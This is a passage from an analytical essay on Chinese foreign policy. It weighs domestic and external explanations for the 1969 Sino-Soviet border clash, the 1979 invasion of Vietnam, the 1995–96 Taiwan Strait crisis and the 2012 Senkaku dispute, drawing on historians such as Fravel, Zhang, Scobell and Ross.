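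Mao's private conversations only modestly support the idea that he expected a Soviet invasion. Chen and Wilson published translations of several of them in *All Under the Heaven Is Great Chaos* and concluded that the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia worried him deeply. But when he discussed it with Albania's defence minister in October 1968, he talked about Soviet troops in Bulgaria and Yugoslavia's fears, and did not mention China's own border. In November he asked an Australian communist whether a world war was coming and admitted he was not sure.

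Because of the Brezhnev Doctrine, Moscow was threatening Mao's regime as well as Chinese territory. The doctrine applied to communist governments that departed from Moscow's line, so a non-communist China would have had less to fear from it. Fravel adds that Beijing thought the Soviets were acting partly to take advantage of the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution. If so, Mao may have been trying to show resolve at a time of weakness, as Fravel thinks he was against India.

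### Why 1969 and not 1967

Fravel's main objection to the domestic explanation is the timing of the clash. If Mao had wanted a foreign crisis to unite or distract the country, he should have started one in 1967, when the disorder was at its height. By March 1969, China was relatively calm.

Supporters of the domestic explanation could reply that Mao did not want unity in 1967, because he was still using the Red Guards against his opponents. He needed it only after he had turned against the Red Guards, and he then needed it in time for the congress. A border battle would also have been riskier in 1967, when the army was busy restoring order.

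This reply is reasonable, but it no longer explains the clash as a diversion. By early 1969 Mao had already decided to end the radical phase and rebuild the party. If he wanted tension with Moscow to help him do that, his aim was domestic mobilization, which is also Yang's term for it.

The planning is a bigger problem for the domestic explanation. The order to prepare an attack came right after the deaths of January 1968, about six months before Mao suppressed the students and fifteen months before the congress. Li and Yang themselves say that Chinese troops were ready to stage an ambush in 1968 and failed only because the Soviets were not drawn in. A successful ambush then would have come too early to be of much use at the congress. The order did call for a "politically advantageous" moment, but it also required commanders to support China's diplomacy, so the advantage sought may have been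 in foreign politics.

The invasion of Czechoslovakia cannot have given Beijing the idea for the attack either, since it came seven months after the first order. The invasion may have made Mao more willing to go through with the attack. Soviet patrols had been aggressive since early 1967, so the external explanation also has to account for why China waited. The first deaths can explain the plan of 1968, and the new clashes and warning shots can explain its revival a year later.

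The external explanation therefore accounts better for the timing. The approaching congress may still have made Mao more willing to approve the plan in February 1969, but Goldstein cites no document from before the ambush in which Mao links the congress to the plan.

### The nuclear scare

Mao seems to have intended a single, limited attack. Zhou told the regional commander that China was fighting a local war and did not want to expand it. After the battle of 15 March, Mao reportedly ordered the army to stop fighting. Gerson finds little sign that nuclear weapons influenced the decision to attack, although both countries had them.

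China's willingness to attack a much stronger power left Soviet leaders unsure what it might do next, a reaction Mao had not expected. They decided to offer talks and make threats at the same time. On 21 March Premier Alexei Kosygin tried to telephone Mao, but the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Meanwhile, Soviet radio broadcasts in Mandarin reminded listeners that Soviet rockets could carry nuclear warheads.

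On 22 March, Mao told Zhou to prepare immediately for negotiations. Yet Beijing gave no substantive answer to Moscow's proposals until 24 May, a month after the congress closed. Gerson suggests that the leaders were busy with the congress, found the tension useful, and did not expect a major war. Here domestic politics probably did prolong the crisis.

In July four senior marshals reported to the leadership that a large Soviet attack was unlikely, and Mao agreed. Then, on 13 August, Soviet troops with tanks and helicopters killed 38 Chinese soldiers at Tielieketi in Xinjiang. Five days later a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear installations. On 27 August CIA director Richard Helms told the press that the Soviets had been asking foreign governments about such a strike.

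Beijing began preparing for war at once. It made plans to evacuate the major cities and told people there to dig air-raid shelters. On 28 August it ordered the border provinces to dissolve their mass organizations, stop factional fighting and hand in weapons. So the war scare helped Mao end the disorder, much as the domestic explanation predicts. But he had not planned on a scare of this kind, and by now the leaders were afraid themselves.

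When Kosygin flew to Beijing on 11 September, some Chinese leaders worried that his plane would be full of commandos. Zhou met him at the airport and told him that China was preoccupied with the Cultural Revolution and did not want a war, but would fight to the end if the Soviets destroyed its nuclear bases. Zhou used China's domestic troubles to reassure the Soviets, whereas leaders who fear looking weak would be expected to hide such troubles.

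The fear peaked in October, when Chinese leaders suspected that Moscow would use the coming border talks as cover for a surprise nuclear attack. Mao and the central leadership left Beijing. On 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it is known to have done so, but the Soviet Union did not attack.

Gerson finds no evidence that Moscow seriously contemplated a nuclear strike and thinks its threats were meant to force China to negotiate. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet defector, later wrote that the defence minister had argued for a massive nuclear attack and that another senior officer had warned it would mean world war. Even if Moscow was bluffing, the alert was dangerous because China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles, which a first strike could have destroyed, and its leaders expected such a strike on very little evidence.

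The ambush had some deterrent effect. Fravel notes that Soviet troops later patrolled the border much less aggressively, because Moscow wanted to avoid another escalation. But the Soviets kept sending more troops to the border. By the mid-1970s they had more than 50 divisions there, a far greater threat than the one Mao had tried to deter.

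## The war with Vietnam in 1979

China's next war was against Vietnam, a communist neighbour it had helped for two decades. By Beijing's count, it gave Hanoi $20 billion in aid to fight the French and the Americans. Relations worsened after North Vietnam's victory in 1975, as Hanoi moved closer to Moscow, forced out ethnic Chinese residents and quarrelled with China over the border. On 17 February 1979 Deng Xiaoping, who had just surpassed Mao's chosen successor in power, launched an invasion of Vietnam, China's largest military operation since the Korean War. Because the invasion came within weeks of Deng's rise, several scholars have looked for a connection between the two.

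### From one regiment to nine armies

Chinese officials counted 752 border clashes in 1977 and 1,100 in 1978. Most were small until August 1978, when Vietnamese soldiers attacked a Chinese patrol near Friendship Pass. Two weeks later, more than 200 Vietnamese troops occupied a ridge that China considered its own.

Xiaoming Zhang's *Deng Xiaoping and China's Decision to go to War with Vietnam* (2010) uses officers' memoirs to reconstruct what followed, since the archives are closed. In September the General Staff, which Deng headed, met to discuss "how to deal with our territory occupied by the Vietnamese forces". It first considered attacking a single Vietnamese regiment at Trung Khanh, an isolated border county where the PLA could keep reinforcements out. But intelligence reports suggested that Vietnam was about to invade Cambodia, whose Khmer Rouge government was China's ally. Most officers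 decided that one regiment was too small a target to influence events in South-East Asia.

On 3 November Vietnam signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union. On the 23rd the General Staff met again and planned to destroy one or two Vietnamese divisions in three to five days. The CMC decided on a limited war on 7 December. The next day it ordered the two military regions facing Vietnam, Guangzhou and Kunming, to be ready by 10 January. According to Zhang's *China's 1979 War with Vietnam*, the order required them to stay within 50 kilometres of the border and finish within two weeks.

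Vietnam began its full invasion of Cambodia on 25 December. Six days later Deng formally proposed the war to an enlarged Politburo meeting, which expanded the plan. The PLA would try to destroy three to five Vietnamese divisions, and two more armies would cross Laos to attack Dien Bien Phu and threaten Hanoi. Leaders dropped the Laos plan in January, when Vietnam already held most of Cambodia. They also postponed the invasion until mid-February because a general whom Deng had sent to the front was appalled at how unprepared the troops were.

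Fravel's theory of a weakening claim fits the September plan quite well, since Vietnamese soldiers had occupied a ridge and the General Staff wanted to retaliate. Zhang thinks the border and the treatment of ethnic Chinese were still the main concerns in November. Fravel's theory explains much less of the final plan, which aimed to punish Vietnam for its conduct across the region without taking its territory.

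### The invasion and its cost

Chinese troops attacked along about 900 kilometres of border. Zhang counts nine regular armies and more than 300,000 men, while the Hoover Institution puts the force at 220,000. The Chinese took the provincial capitals of Cao Bang and Lao Cai, then Lang Son, which guards the approach to Hanoi. Beijing announced its withdrawal on 5 March and completed it on 16 March.

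The PLA had expected to outnumber the Vietnamese by eight to one. But it had not counted the militia, who numbered 40,000 to 50,000 around Cao Bang alone, and the real ratio there was about two to one. Its maps were based on a French edition from 1938. Mountains, jungle and ambushes delayed two divisions that were supposed to get behind Cao Bang within a day.

Estimates of the losses vary widely.

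| Source | Chinese losses | Vietnamese losses |
|---|---|---|
| Later Chinese sources, cited by Zhang | 6,900 killed, about 15,000 wounded | 57,000 killed and wounded |
| Beijing, May 1979 | 20,000 killed and wounded | – |
| Hanoi Radio, March 1979 | 42,000 killed and wounded | – |
| King Chen (1987) | up to 25,000 killed, 37,000 wounded | – |
| Hoover Institution | about 30,000 killed, 35,000 wounded | about 30,000 killed, 35,000 wounded |

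The lower figure for Chinese wounded has some support. An internal medical report listed 10,202 wounded soldiers in the Guangzhou region's hospitals, and unofficial Chinese sources give 5,074 for the Yunnan front, for a total of about 15,300. However, all these numbers come from the Chinese side, and they don't help verify the number of dead.

### Deng, Hua and the army

When Mao died in September 1976, Hua Guofeng became head of the party, the government and the CMC. A month later he ordered the arrest of the "Gang of Four", a radical group that included Mao's widow. Deng, whom Mao had purged for a second time in the spring of 1976, returned in July 1977 as a vice-chairman of the party and chief of the General Staff.

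*The Fall of Hua Guofeng*, a book chapter by Joseph Torigian, finds no real policy differences between Hua and Deng and argues that their contest depended largely on control of the army. This contradicts the usual account, in which Hua was a dogmatic Maoist and Deng defeated him over reform. In March 1978 an explosion sank a destroyer and killed 134 people. Deng criticized the navy's political commissar, Su Zhenhua, who reportedly complained to Hua, though Hua later denied this. Hua then planned to inspect the fleet. That spring, officers in the army's political department also resisted wording that Deng wanted in a policy document. Torigian thinks these incidents persuaded Deng to weaken Hua and his ally Wang Dongxing. If so, the rivalry began a few months before the first plan to attack Vietnam, and Deng could have seen a political use for the war from the start.

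The balance between Hua and Deng shifted at the Central Work Conference, which brought provincial, military and central leaders together on 10 November to discuss the economy. Two days later Chen Yun, a veteran economic planner, insisted that the delegates first deal with the injustices of the Cultural Revolution. Others joined in and criticized Wang and several other officials who had benefited from it. The conference closed on 15 December, and the Central Committee's Third Plenum ended a week later. The plenum put Chen on the Politburo Standing Committee and made economic modernization the party's main task. Hua kept his titles, but Deng was now the dominant figure.

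That November, people in Beijing began putting up political posters on what became known as Democracy Wall, in the Xidan district. Some attacked officials who had risen under Mao, and others demanded democracy. At first Deng told foreign visitors that the posters were legal. In late March 1979, after the troops had come home, police arrested Wei Jingsheng, an electrician who had warned in a poster that Deng could become a dictator. A court later sentenced him to fifteen years in prison, partly for giving a foreigner information about the war.

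The protests are weak evidence that the war was a diversion. The General Staff had begun planning it in September, before the posters went up, and many of the early posters helped Deng against his rivals. He could also suppress the movement once he no longer wanted it, as he did that spring.

### How divided the leaders were

King Chen, a political scientist who wrote an early study of the war, described "repeated, prolonged debates" at the Central Work Conference. In his account, the Politburo was deeply divided and Deng's style of leadership helped win it over. Andrew Scobell, in a 2003 book on China's use of force, also found civilian and military leaders divided, and treated the decision as part of the struggle to succeed Mao. Gerald Segal, by contrast, had concluded in 1985 that politics among the top leaders played little part.

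Zhang sides more with Segal on the question of debate. He finds that Indochina was not on the Work Conference's agenda and that nobody seriously debated the war at a high level. Everyone at the Politburo meeting of 31 December, including Hua, apparently supported it. Ye Jianying, the most influential of the old marshals, reportedly opposed the war and was in Shanghai that day. Defence Minister Xu Xiangqian disliked aligning with the United States, but got no support and ended up helping to plan the campaign.

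Deng's opponents may also have wanted to use force. In January 1979 Geng Biao, the CMC's secretary-general, said that Wang Dongxing and Su Zhenhua had proposed in November that China send troops or ships to Cambodia. If they did, military action is hard to attribute to one faction. But Geng was not entirely open, since he didn't mention the invasion force already gathering on the border.

In Brookings' *Elite politics and foreign policy in China from Mao to Xi*, Torigian writes that the war was very unpopular among the elite but still raised Deng's standing against Hua, because it showed that Deng could get his way. This is compatible with a unanimous meeting, since officials who disliked the war had good reason to keep quiet. It also explains how Deng could gain from a war in which the army did badly. Torigian also suggests that Deng may have started the war partly to strengthen his position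 against Hua, but calls the evidence circumstantial.

### A contest Deng had largely won

The dates weaken the idea that Deng needed a war to defeat Hua. When the CMC decided to fight on 7 December, the Work Conference had been strengthening Deng's position for nearly four weeks. The Third Plenum had strengthened it further by the time he took his proposal to the Politburo. He gained this position through party meetings, two months before troops crossed the border.

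Hua was not resisting much either, and Torigian calls the contest one-sided. Frederick Teiwes, a scholar of Chinese elite politics, thinks that when unexpected events weakened Hua, Deng tried to lower tensions and return to the modernization plan the two men shared. If he is right, there was little struggle for the war to settle. Teiwes and Sun, in *Hua Guofeng, Deng Xiaoping, and Reversing the Verdict*, similarly question the usual account that Deng defeated Hua in a dispute over whether to vindicate the 1976 Tiananmen protesters.

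Deng took other political risks. In mid-December he agreed to establish diplomatic relations with the United States even though Washington intended to keep selling arms to Taiwan. A leader worried about his rivals would have hesitated to give them such an issue to use against him. Deng then toured the United States and Japan for well over a week, returning only days before the invasion.

Deng was less sure of the army. On 20 December senior officers began an enlarged CMC meeting at which they traded bitter accusations about the Cultural Revolution, and Deng ended it two weeks later without agreement. Zhang Sheng, then on the General Staff, later argued that the turmoil might have continued without the war and that Deng probably used the war to reassert control. But the meeting started twelve days after the order to prepare for war, so it cannot have prompted the decision and at most gave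 Deng another reason to go ahead.

Deng's appointments are better evidence that he cared about the army's loyalty. In *Deng Xiaoping's Long War*, Zhang (2015) reports that Deng lacked confidence in the Guangzhou command, where many officers had served under Lin Biao, whom the party condemned as a traitor after his death in 1971. In early December 1978, one of Deng's former subordinates became a deputy commander there. Deng also replaced the Kunming commander, though this was rumoured to be because of a feud between that general and Xu Shiyou, who led the invasion from Guangxi.

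Distrust of officers also interfered with the fighting. Wu Zhong, a deputy commander, was closing in on Cao Bang when he lost his command because of an investigation into his conduct during the Cultural Revolution. Xu handed the operation to another deputy, whose troops were still fighting their way towards the city. Three days later Xu realized that only a small force was defending it. Saunders expects Xi's purges to have the same effect on a larger scale.

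If Deng went to war to secure the army's loyalty, he only partly succeeded. In April 1979 some officers on a training course in Nanjing said that the Third Plenum had adopted the wrong policies. According to Torigian, Deng was still worried in 1980 that Hua was seeking support among the troops, and Hua remained party chairman until June 1981. The Hoover Institution says that the power struggle triggered the war and that Deng wanted to make Hua give up supreme power, but this puts too much weight on a motive with little direct evidence. Deng probably expected the war to show that the army obeyed him, but he seems to have been able to start it because most of the elite already obeyed him.

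### Moscow, Washington and reform

The foreign policy reasons for the war are easier to document. Zhang thinks Deng wanted to break up what he saw as Soviet encirclement, strengthen ties with the United States and protect economic reform. In *Deng Xiaoping and China's Invasion of Vietnam* (2015), a short summary of his later book, he calls the conflict "Deng Xiaoping's War" and doubts that China could have avoided it once Deng was in charge. He also warns that the Chinese sources serve the government's interests.

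Deng gave the Central Committee three reasons for the war. China had to take the lead against the Soviet Union because the Americans, Japanese and Europeans were afraid to. It could not modernize safely while Moscow threatened it from the north and Vietnam from the south. And after thirty years without a war, nobody could be sure the army was still good enough. Zhang presents these as the arguments Deng used to win over his colleagues, but takes them from a speech of 16 March 1979, the day the withdrawal ended, when Deng had to justify a campaign that had brought heavy losses.

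China's preparations suggest that its leaders really did fear Moscow. The General Staff estimated that the Soviet Union had 54 divisions near the Chinese and Mongolian borders, two-thirds of them short of men and equipment, and judged a large attack unlikely. Leaders still put their northern forces on higher alert, and they kept the war short partly to avoid provoking Moscow. Chen Yun, whom Deng consulted privately, helped convince him that a brief campaign would not bring in the Soviets or do much harm to the economy.

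Deng told President Jimmy Carter about the plan in Washington on 29 January. The next morning Carter read him a statement that called an invasion "a serious mistake" and strongly urged him not to approve it. *Logics of War in the Era of Reform and Opening*, Kelly's study using declassified records from three countries, shows why this had little effect. Carter had also offered to share intelligence, and no American official suggested that China might lose access to technology or investment. Deng concluded that Washington would criticize him publicly but tolerate the attack.

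Li Shenzhi, one of Deng's foreign policy advisers, later said that Deng considered attacking a Soviet ally "a vital move" to show that Chinese and American interests coincided. Norton (2017), reviewing *Deng Xiaoping's Long War*, finds this explanation convincing and lists rehabilitating and modernizing the army among Deng's other aims.

### Deng's position and the party's rule

Deng and Hua were competing to lead the party. Hua was a loyal communist who wanted much the same economic policies as Deng, and the party would have stayed in power whichever of them won. Even if Deng had gone to war purely to beat Hua, he would have been acting to protect his own position, not out of regime insecurity.

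Kelly's argument concerns the safety of party rule. The Cultural Revolution had damaged the party's claim to govern, and Deng hoped to repair it by raising living standards. Growth needed foreign technology and calm borders, and Deng believed a short war would make the borders calmer. On 16 February, the day before the invasion, he told senior officials that China hoped to postpone a world war until at least the end of the century so that it could modernize.

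Each step in this reasoning is plausible, but the connection to the party's survival depends largely on Kelly's interpretation. Deng said in early 1979 that modernization would decide the fate of the country and the nation, and Kelly infers that it would decide the party's fate too. Any Chinese government trying to catch up with richer neighbours might have said the same about modernization. Deng admitted that the war also endangered the growth it was supposed to protect, and the CIA thought the cost of the fighting might have delayed modernization in the short term. Worry about the party's legitimacy helps explain why Deng cared so much about growth, but his view of the Soviet Union better explains why he thought a war would help.

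Deng also told the officials that the conflict was a chance to unite the public behind the party and its modernization drive. Kelly compares this to Mao's use of foreign tension, but domestic mobilization looks more like a benefit that Deng hoped to get from a war he had already chosen than his reason for fighting it. The military planning came three months before the Third Plenum made modernization the party's main task. The army also hid its preparations by moving troops at night and keeping radio silence, and the Central Committee did not notify party organizations across the country until 14 February.

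In the same speech Deng said China must not let Hanoi conclude that the "Chinese are weak and can be bullied". Lei Yingfu used nearly the same words in his memoirs to explain the attacks of 1958 and 1962. Deng's version is better evidence because he spoke just before the fighting began. But he was arguing against appeasing the Soviet Union and its allies, not describing trouble at home. Chinese leaders apparently worried about looking weak whether or not they faced domestic problems.

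### The hilltop battles of the 1980s

The war did not bring the calm border that Deng had promised. Zhang lists six major clashes between July 1980 and January 1987, and the two armies shelled each other in between. In the spring of 1984, Chinese troops stormed several hilltops on the border between Yunnan and Vietnam, including Laoshan, and held them against counter-attacks.

Fravel's theory of declining claims does not explain these assaults. Little land was in dispute, and the two countries split it evenly in the 1999 settlement. Vietnam kept large forces on the border after 1979, which might count as a shift in the local balance, but its economy was failing and it was fighting a second war in Cambodia, so it was in a poor position to take land from China.

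Regime insecurity is no better an explanation, because by 1984 Hua had lost the chairmanship, Deng was firmly in control and the economy was growing fast.

Vietnam's occupation of Cambodia better explains the continued border fighting. According to Norton, Deng told the army to keep fighting along the border until Vietnam withdrew from Cambodia, and commanders used the battles to give their troops combat experience. The pressure forced Vietnam to keep soldiers in the north that it could have used elsewhere, at a heavy cost to its economy. Vietnam left Cambodia in 1989, by which time its Soviet ally was also in decline.

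## The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96

In July 1995 China began firing missiles into the sea off Taiwan. Deng Xiaoping was by then too ill to take part in such decisions, and Jiang Zemin, the party's leader, had little military experience. In *Show of Force*, Scobell (1999) calls the confrontation the first crisis of the post-Deng era.

### Lee Teng-hui's visit to Cornell

The Nationalists had long ruled Taiwan as a one-party state. They agreed with Beijing that there was only one China but disputed who should govern it. Democratization undid that agreement. The government lifted martial law and legalized other parties, including the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which wanted independence. Politicians born on Taiwan, among them President Lee Teng-hui, replaced those who had fled the mainland in 1949. Fravel cites figures showing that support for formal independence rose from 8% in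 1989 to 27% in 1994.

Lee also wanted more recognition abroad, so he campaigned for a United Nations seat for Taiwan and offered aid to governments that would recognize it. In January 1995 Jiang made eight proposals for reunification talks. Lee replied in April that "two sovereign entities" governed the two sides, and that Beijing should renounce force before any negotiation.

Meanwhile Lee was seeking a visa to speak at Cornell University, where he had studied. A Nationalist-funded institute had hired a Washington lobbying firm for $4.5 million, and the firm lobbied Congress to support the visit. In April Secretary of State Warren Christopher told China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, that a visa would be inconsistent with America's unofficial relations with Taiwan. Congress then backed the visit almost unanimously, and on 22 May President Bill Clinton gave way. In his speech at Cornell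 in June, Lee spoke repeatedly of "the Republic of China on Taiwan".

### Missiles and carriers

China cancelled official visits, recalled its ambassador and demanded "concrete actions" from Washington. In late July it fired six missiles into an area about 80 to 100 miles from Taiwan, and in August it held naval and air exercises. Clinton assured Jiang in a confidential letter that the United States opposed Taiwanese independence, but his officials refused to sign a new communiqué on the subject. The two presidents met in New York in October. Gunness and Saunders (2022), in *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War*, think people might remember the crisis as ending with that meeting if China had not fired more missiles the next spring.

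China turned its attention to Taiwan's elections. Before the legislative vote of 2 December 1995, it held exercises with 17,000 troops and 300 naval vessels, including a practice landing on Dongshan Island. The Nationalists kept their majority by only two seats. Chinese leaders seem to have concluded that the exercises had worked, and in January Jiang ordered larger ones before Taiwan's first democratic presidential election on 23 March 1996.

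On 8 March China fired three missiles into waters near Keelung and Kaohsiung, Taiwan's main northern and southern ports, and on 13 March it fired a fourth. An estimated 150,000 troops took part in that month's manoeuvres. On 10 March American officials decided to send two aircraft carriers with their escorts. The *Independence* moved to waters east of Taiwan, while the *Nimitz* sailed slowly from the Persian Gulf and never came close to the island. Lee won the presidential election with more than half the vote.

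China took care to avoid a war. It announced the target zones in advance and told Washington, through a visiting senior diplomat, that it would not attack. Whiting, in *China's Use of Force, 1950-96, and Taiwan*, finds the same mixture of risk-taking and risk management in eight Chinese military engagements. But Beijing misjudged the American response. According to Scobell, it expected one carrier group at most. Washington had said almost nothing about the November exercises, so Chinese leaders had little reason to expect more.

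### A dispute the party could not settle by giving ground

During the same years, China was dropping most of its territorial claims against Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan and getting their help against Uighur separatists. It could not make similar concessions over Taiwan, which Fravel classes as a homeland dispute, because the party had tied its legitimacy to unification. The party could present its concessions over mountain pasture as good neighbourliness, but accepting Taiwan's independence would have meant abandoning a goal by which it had asked the public to judge it.

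In 1984 the party offered Taiwan "one country, two systems", the formula it applied to Hong Kong, and indicated that Taiwan could keep its own armed forces. But it would not give up its claim to sovereignty over the island, which left it with delay or force. Delay had suited Beijing since 1979 because growing trade and contact seemed likely to bring the island closer, and Taiwanese investment helped the mainland economy. Delay became much less attractive once Taiwan appeared to be moving away. Until then China had threatened force if Taiwan declared independence or a foreign power intervened. Scobell reports that senior officers helped add "deliberate procrastination" in talks as another ground for war.

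Fear of losing power gave the party reasons to avoid a war over Taiwan as well as to threaten one. *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* (Ross, 2000) draws on interviews with Chinese policy advisers between 1996 and 2000. The advisers recognized that failing to respond to a declaration of independence would damage the government's legitimacy at home, but they also expected a war with the United States to derail economic modernization and make China's social problems harder to manage.

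### Jiang and the generals

In mid-June 1995, after Lee's return from the United States, the party's leading group on Taiwan policy held an emergency meeting. The group normally had one military member, but Liu Huaqing and Zhang Zhen, the two most senior generals, also attended. According to Scobell, three angry officers confronted Jiang and Qian and insisted on harsher action. Gunness and Saunders cite press and intelligence reports that Jiang had at first preferred a diplomatic response. Lee had just rebuffed Jiang's eight proposals, which may have weakened Jiang against the hardliners. The Politburo Standing Committee then chose the missile tests from a list of military options, reportedly without full agreement.

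It is uncertain how far the generals drove the decision. Michael Swaine, who has studied how Beijing makes its Taiwan policy, questioned the reports that officers were hawkish, and Ross describes the leaders as agreeing that force was necessary. Chinese civilian researchers told Scobell that the army had been more aggressive than the foreign ministry, while military researchers denied it, but both groups had an interest in protecting their own institutions.

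Scobell believes the reports but doubts that the officers were as warlike as they sounded. They made their fiercest threats before the March 1996 exercises, after months to prepare, rather than in the summer of 1995, when they were angriest. They also stood to gain from sounding warlike, because the army wanted a larger budget and wanted the public to forget its part in the Tiananmen killings. China announced the March missile tests on the day its legislature opened its annual session.

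If Jiang did give way to the army, he would have accepted force because he was too weak to refuse it, which is the opposite of elite consolidation. His own position was also in much more doubt than the party's. He soon embraced the policy, boarding a command ship that October to watch naval exercises. *Making Sense of War Games in the Taiwan Strait* (1997) attributes the harder line mainly to political change on Taiwan, and partly to the last stage of the transfer of power in Beijing.

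A dispute with Japan soon afterwards supports that order of importance. Chinese military researchers told Scobell that in the winter of 1996–97 the army wanted its warships to protect Hong Kong and Taiwanese activists at the disputed Senkaku Islands, but that the foreign ministry vetoed the idea. Deng was dying, Jiang still needed the generals, and a stand against Japan would have pleased nationalists. If a succession and an angry army were enough to make China use force, it should have done so then.

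### Nationalism after 1989

The Tiananmen protests had shown how little many educated young people believed in the party, and nationalism offered it another way to justify its rule. In 1995 that nationalism put pressure on the leaders. Six years after Tiananmen, they could hardly ignore the large groups of students at Tsinghua University in Beijing and elsewhere who protested against Lee's visit, accused the party of weakness and demanded a harsher response.

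Scobell also cites a December 1995 poll of Beijing residents, in which 64.3% rated the government's record on national defence as good or very good. He takes this as a sign of massive support for the government's handling of the crisis. But the question was about defence in general, and without an earlier poll nobody can tell whether the missiles changed public opinion.

This was not a diversionary war, because the protesters were angry about Taiwan itself and the party was not using it to distract them from something else. The exercises also followed events abroad, first Lee's speech and then the two elections. Public anger probably made it riskier for Jiang to do nothing. But none of these accounts quotes a Chinese leader in 1995 saying that the party's rule was at stake, so that part of the explanation is an inference.

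### Coercion and a weakening claim

Ross treats the crisis as coercive diplomacy, which means threatening another government with increasingly serious consequences until it changes its policy. In his account, China wanted Washington to stop encouraging Taiwanese independence and Lee to stop pursuing it. China combined diplomacy with limited shows of force, got only the private assurances that American presidents had given since Richard Nixon, and set the issue aside until it had more leverage. American officials kept quiet about the exercises because they thought China needed to vent its anger. Chinese leaders concluded that Washington had not understood the message and decided to send a stronger one.

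This explains the escalation well, but not why Beijing cared enough about a university speech to risk a confrontation. Fravel's theory of declining claim strength offers a reason. China held none of Taiwan and could not invade it, so it was sensitive to any further loss. Opinion on the island was turning towards independence, and the United States seemed to be helping. President George H. W. Bush had sold Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters in 1992, and Clinton had upgraded official contacts in 1994.

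Fravel's theory fits the case only loosely, because neither the land China held nor the reach of its forces changed much in 1995. Instead, it had become less likely that Taiwan's people would ever agree to unification, or that Washington would restrain them if they did not. Fravel does allow for political acts such as elections, but an opinion poll in which roughly three-quarters of people still did not support independence is very different from new troops on a border.

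The F-16s strengthened Taiwan's military, but according to Scobell, China did not protest strongly when Bush announced the sale. China responded to Lee's visit by firing missiles, even though the visit gave Taiwan no new weapons. The leaders were reacting to a change in what people on Taiwan wanted and in what Washington seemed willing to endorse, which threatened an aim on which the party had staked its standing. The change also threatened interests beyond the party's own. Fravel thinks the dispute over Taiwan might outlast communist rule, and Scobell points out that an independent Taiwan backed by the United States would also be a military danger to the mainland.

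### What the missiles achieved

Scobell judged the campaign largely successful because China avoided war and Taiwan's leaders became more careful. Washington also became more careful. When Lee stopped in Hawaii in 1997, American officials told him not to schedule meetings with state officials. In Shanghai in 1998, Clinton became the first American president to say publicly that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, two Chinas, or Taiwanese membership in organizations that require statehood.

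The public commitment contained little that was new, and on independence it was weaker than what China already had. In his confidential letter of August 1995, Clinton had said that the United States "opposed" independence, but in public the United States said only that it did "not support" independence. China had gained a commitment made in public and a place for Taiwan on the agenda of summits.

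Other scholars, including John Garver, argued that the missiles had forced Clinton to reverse his policy and that Washington needed to be tougher. Ross replies that both sides got what they wanted, since the carriers preserved America's reputation for defending its partners. He also thinks the confrontation was avoidable, because the White House returned so readily to its 1994 policy.

China's gains came with setbacks. The Pentagon made planning for a war with China a priority and sought closer coordination with Taiwan's forces. In April 1996 Japan agreed to give logistical support to American forces in the region. On Taiwan, the missiles made unification less popular than ever, and in 2000 voters elected the DPP's candidate, Chen Shui-bian. Chinese advisers told Ross that these setbacks were acceptable, because Beijing had never counted on winning Taiwan's affection. They may have been rationalizing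 a bad result, but a party that mainly wanted to prevent independence, and could wait for unification, might reasonably have reached the same judgment.

### The near-crises of 1999 and 2002

In July 1999, Lee Teng-hui told a German broadcaster that Taiwan and the mainland had a "special state-to-state relationship", which went further than his 1995 speech at Cornell. China cancelled a planned meeting between senior negotiators, held exercises in Fujian and repeatedly sent aircraft across the midline of the Strait, as it would do far more often from 2022. In *Tensions Across the Strait*, Anderson (1999) thought the risk of a clash was the highest since March 1996.

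This time Washington reacted within days. On 13 July the State Department restated the one-China policy, under which the United States had official relations only with Beijing. On 18 July Clinton telephoned Jiang to say the same. He also postponed an arms sales mission to Taiwan, and China fired no missiles.

In August 2002 President Chen said that there was "one country on each side" of the Strait. American officials again said within days that their policy had not changed, and a White House spokesperson added that the United States did not support independence. China responded only with harsh statements. Beijing was going through another succession, with Jiang due to hand the party leadership to Hu Jintao that November, but it did not lead to a show of force.

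Fravel concludes that the United States prevented both crises by reassuring Beijing that its position was not getting worse. The contrast with 1995 supports him, because Washington had helped to cause the alarm that year and offered its assurances late and in private. The cases are less distinct than they look, though, because China did hold exercises in 1999, and Fravel himself calls 1995–96 a borderline use of force.

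Deterrence may also have helped restrain Beijing. After 1996 Chinese planners assumed that the United States would almost certainly fight if China attacked Taiwan, and some advisers began to look for responses short of war. By 1999 the United States had also reassured Beijing that it would not support independence for Taiwan. It is impossible to tell from these two cases whether this reassurance or the fear of American intervention mattered more.

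## Force short of war since 2012

In the autumn of 2012, as Hu Jintao prepared to hand over the party leadership, China was in its sharpest confrontation with Japan for decades, though neither side fired a shot. China has fought no wars since, but under Xi Jinping it has pressed its claims with coast guard patrols, a deadly brawl on the Indian border and large exercises around Taiwan. Some scholars attribute this behaviour to the leadership's sense of insecurity at home.

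### The Senkaku Islands in 2012

Japan has administered the Senkakus, which China calls the Diaoyu Islands, since 1972. For most of that time, Beijing said little about its claim. Fravel counts only 29 *People's Daily* articles with the islands in their title between 1987 and 2005 in *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands*. The party could have used the dispute to distract people after Tiananmen, but it hardly did.

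In September 2010 Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain whose boat had collided with two of its coast guard ships near the islands. Japan had usually deported intruders within 48 hours, but this time it moved to prosecute the captain under Japanese law. China froze high-level exchanges, arrested four Japanese citizens and threatened further measures until Japan released him. It then sent government ships towards the islands about once a month, though they rarely came within 12 nautical miles.

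In April 2012 Tokyo's nationalist governor, Shintaro Ishihara, announced a campaign to buy three of the islands from their private owner. Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda decided that the national government should buy them instead, to prevent Ishihara from acquiring them. On 9 September Hu personally asked Noda not to go ahead. Japan completed the purchase two days later.

The party had suspended Bo Xilai, an ambitious Politburo member, from his posts days before Ishihara's announcement. Growth was slowing faster than expected, and the leaders were still arguing over who would join the new Politburo at the 18th Party Congress in November.

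China responded by drawing legal baselines around the islands and patrolling inside the 12-mile limit. Its government ships had entered those waters only four times before September 2012, but they made 66 patrols there in the following year.

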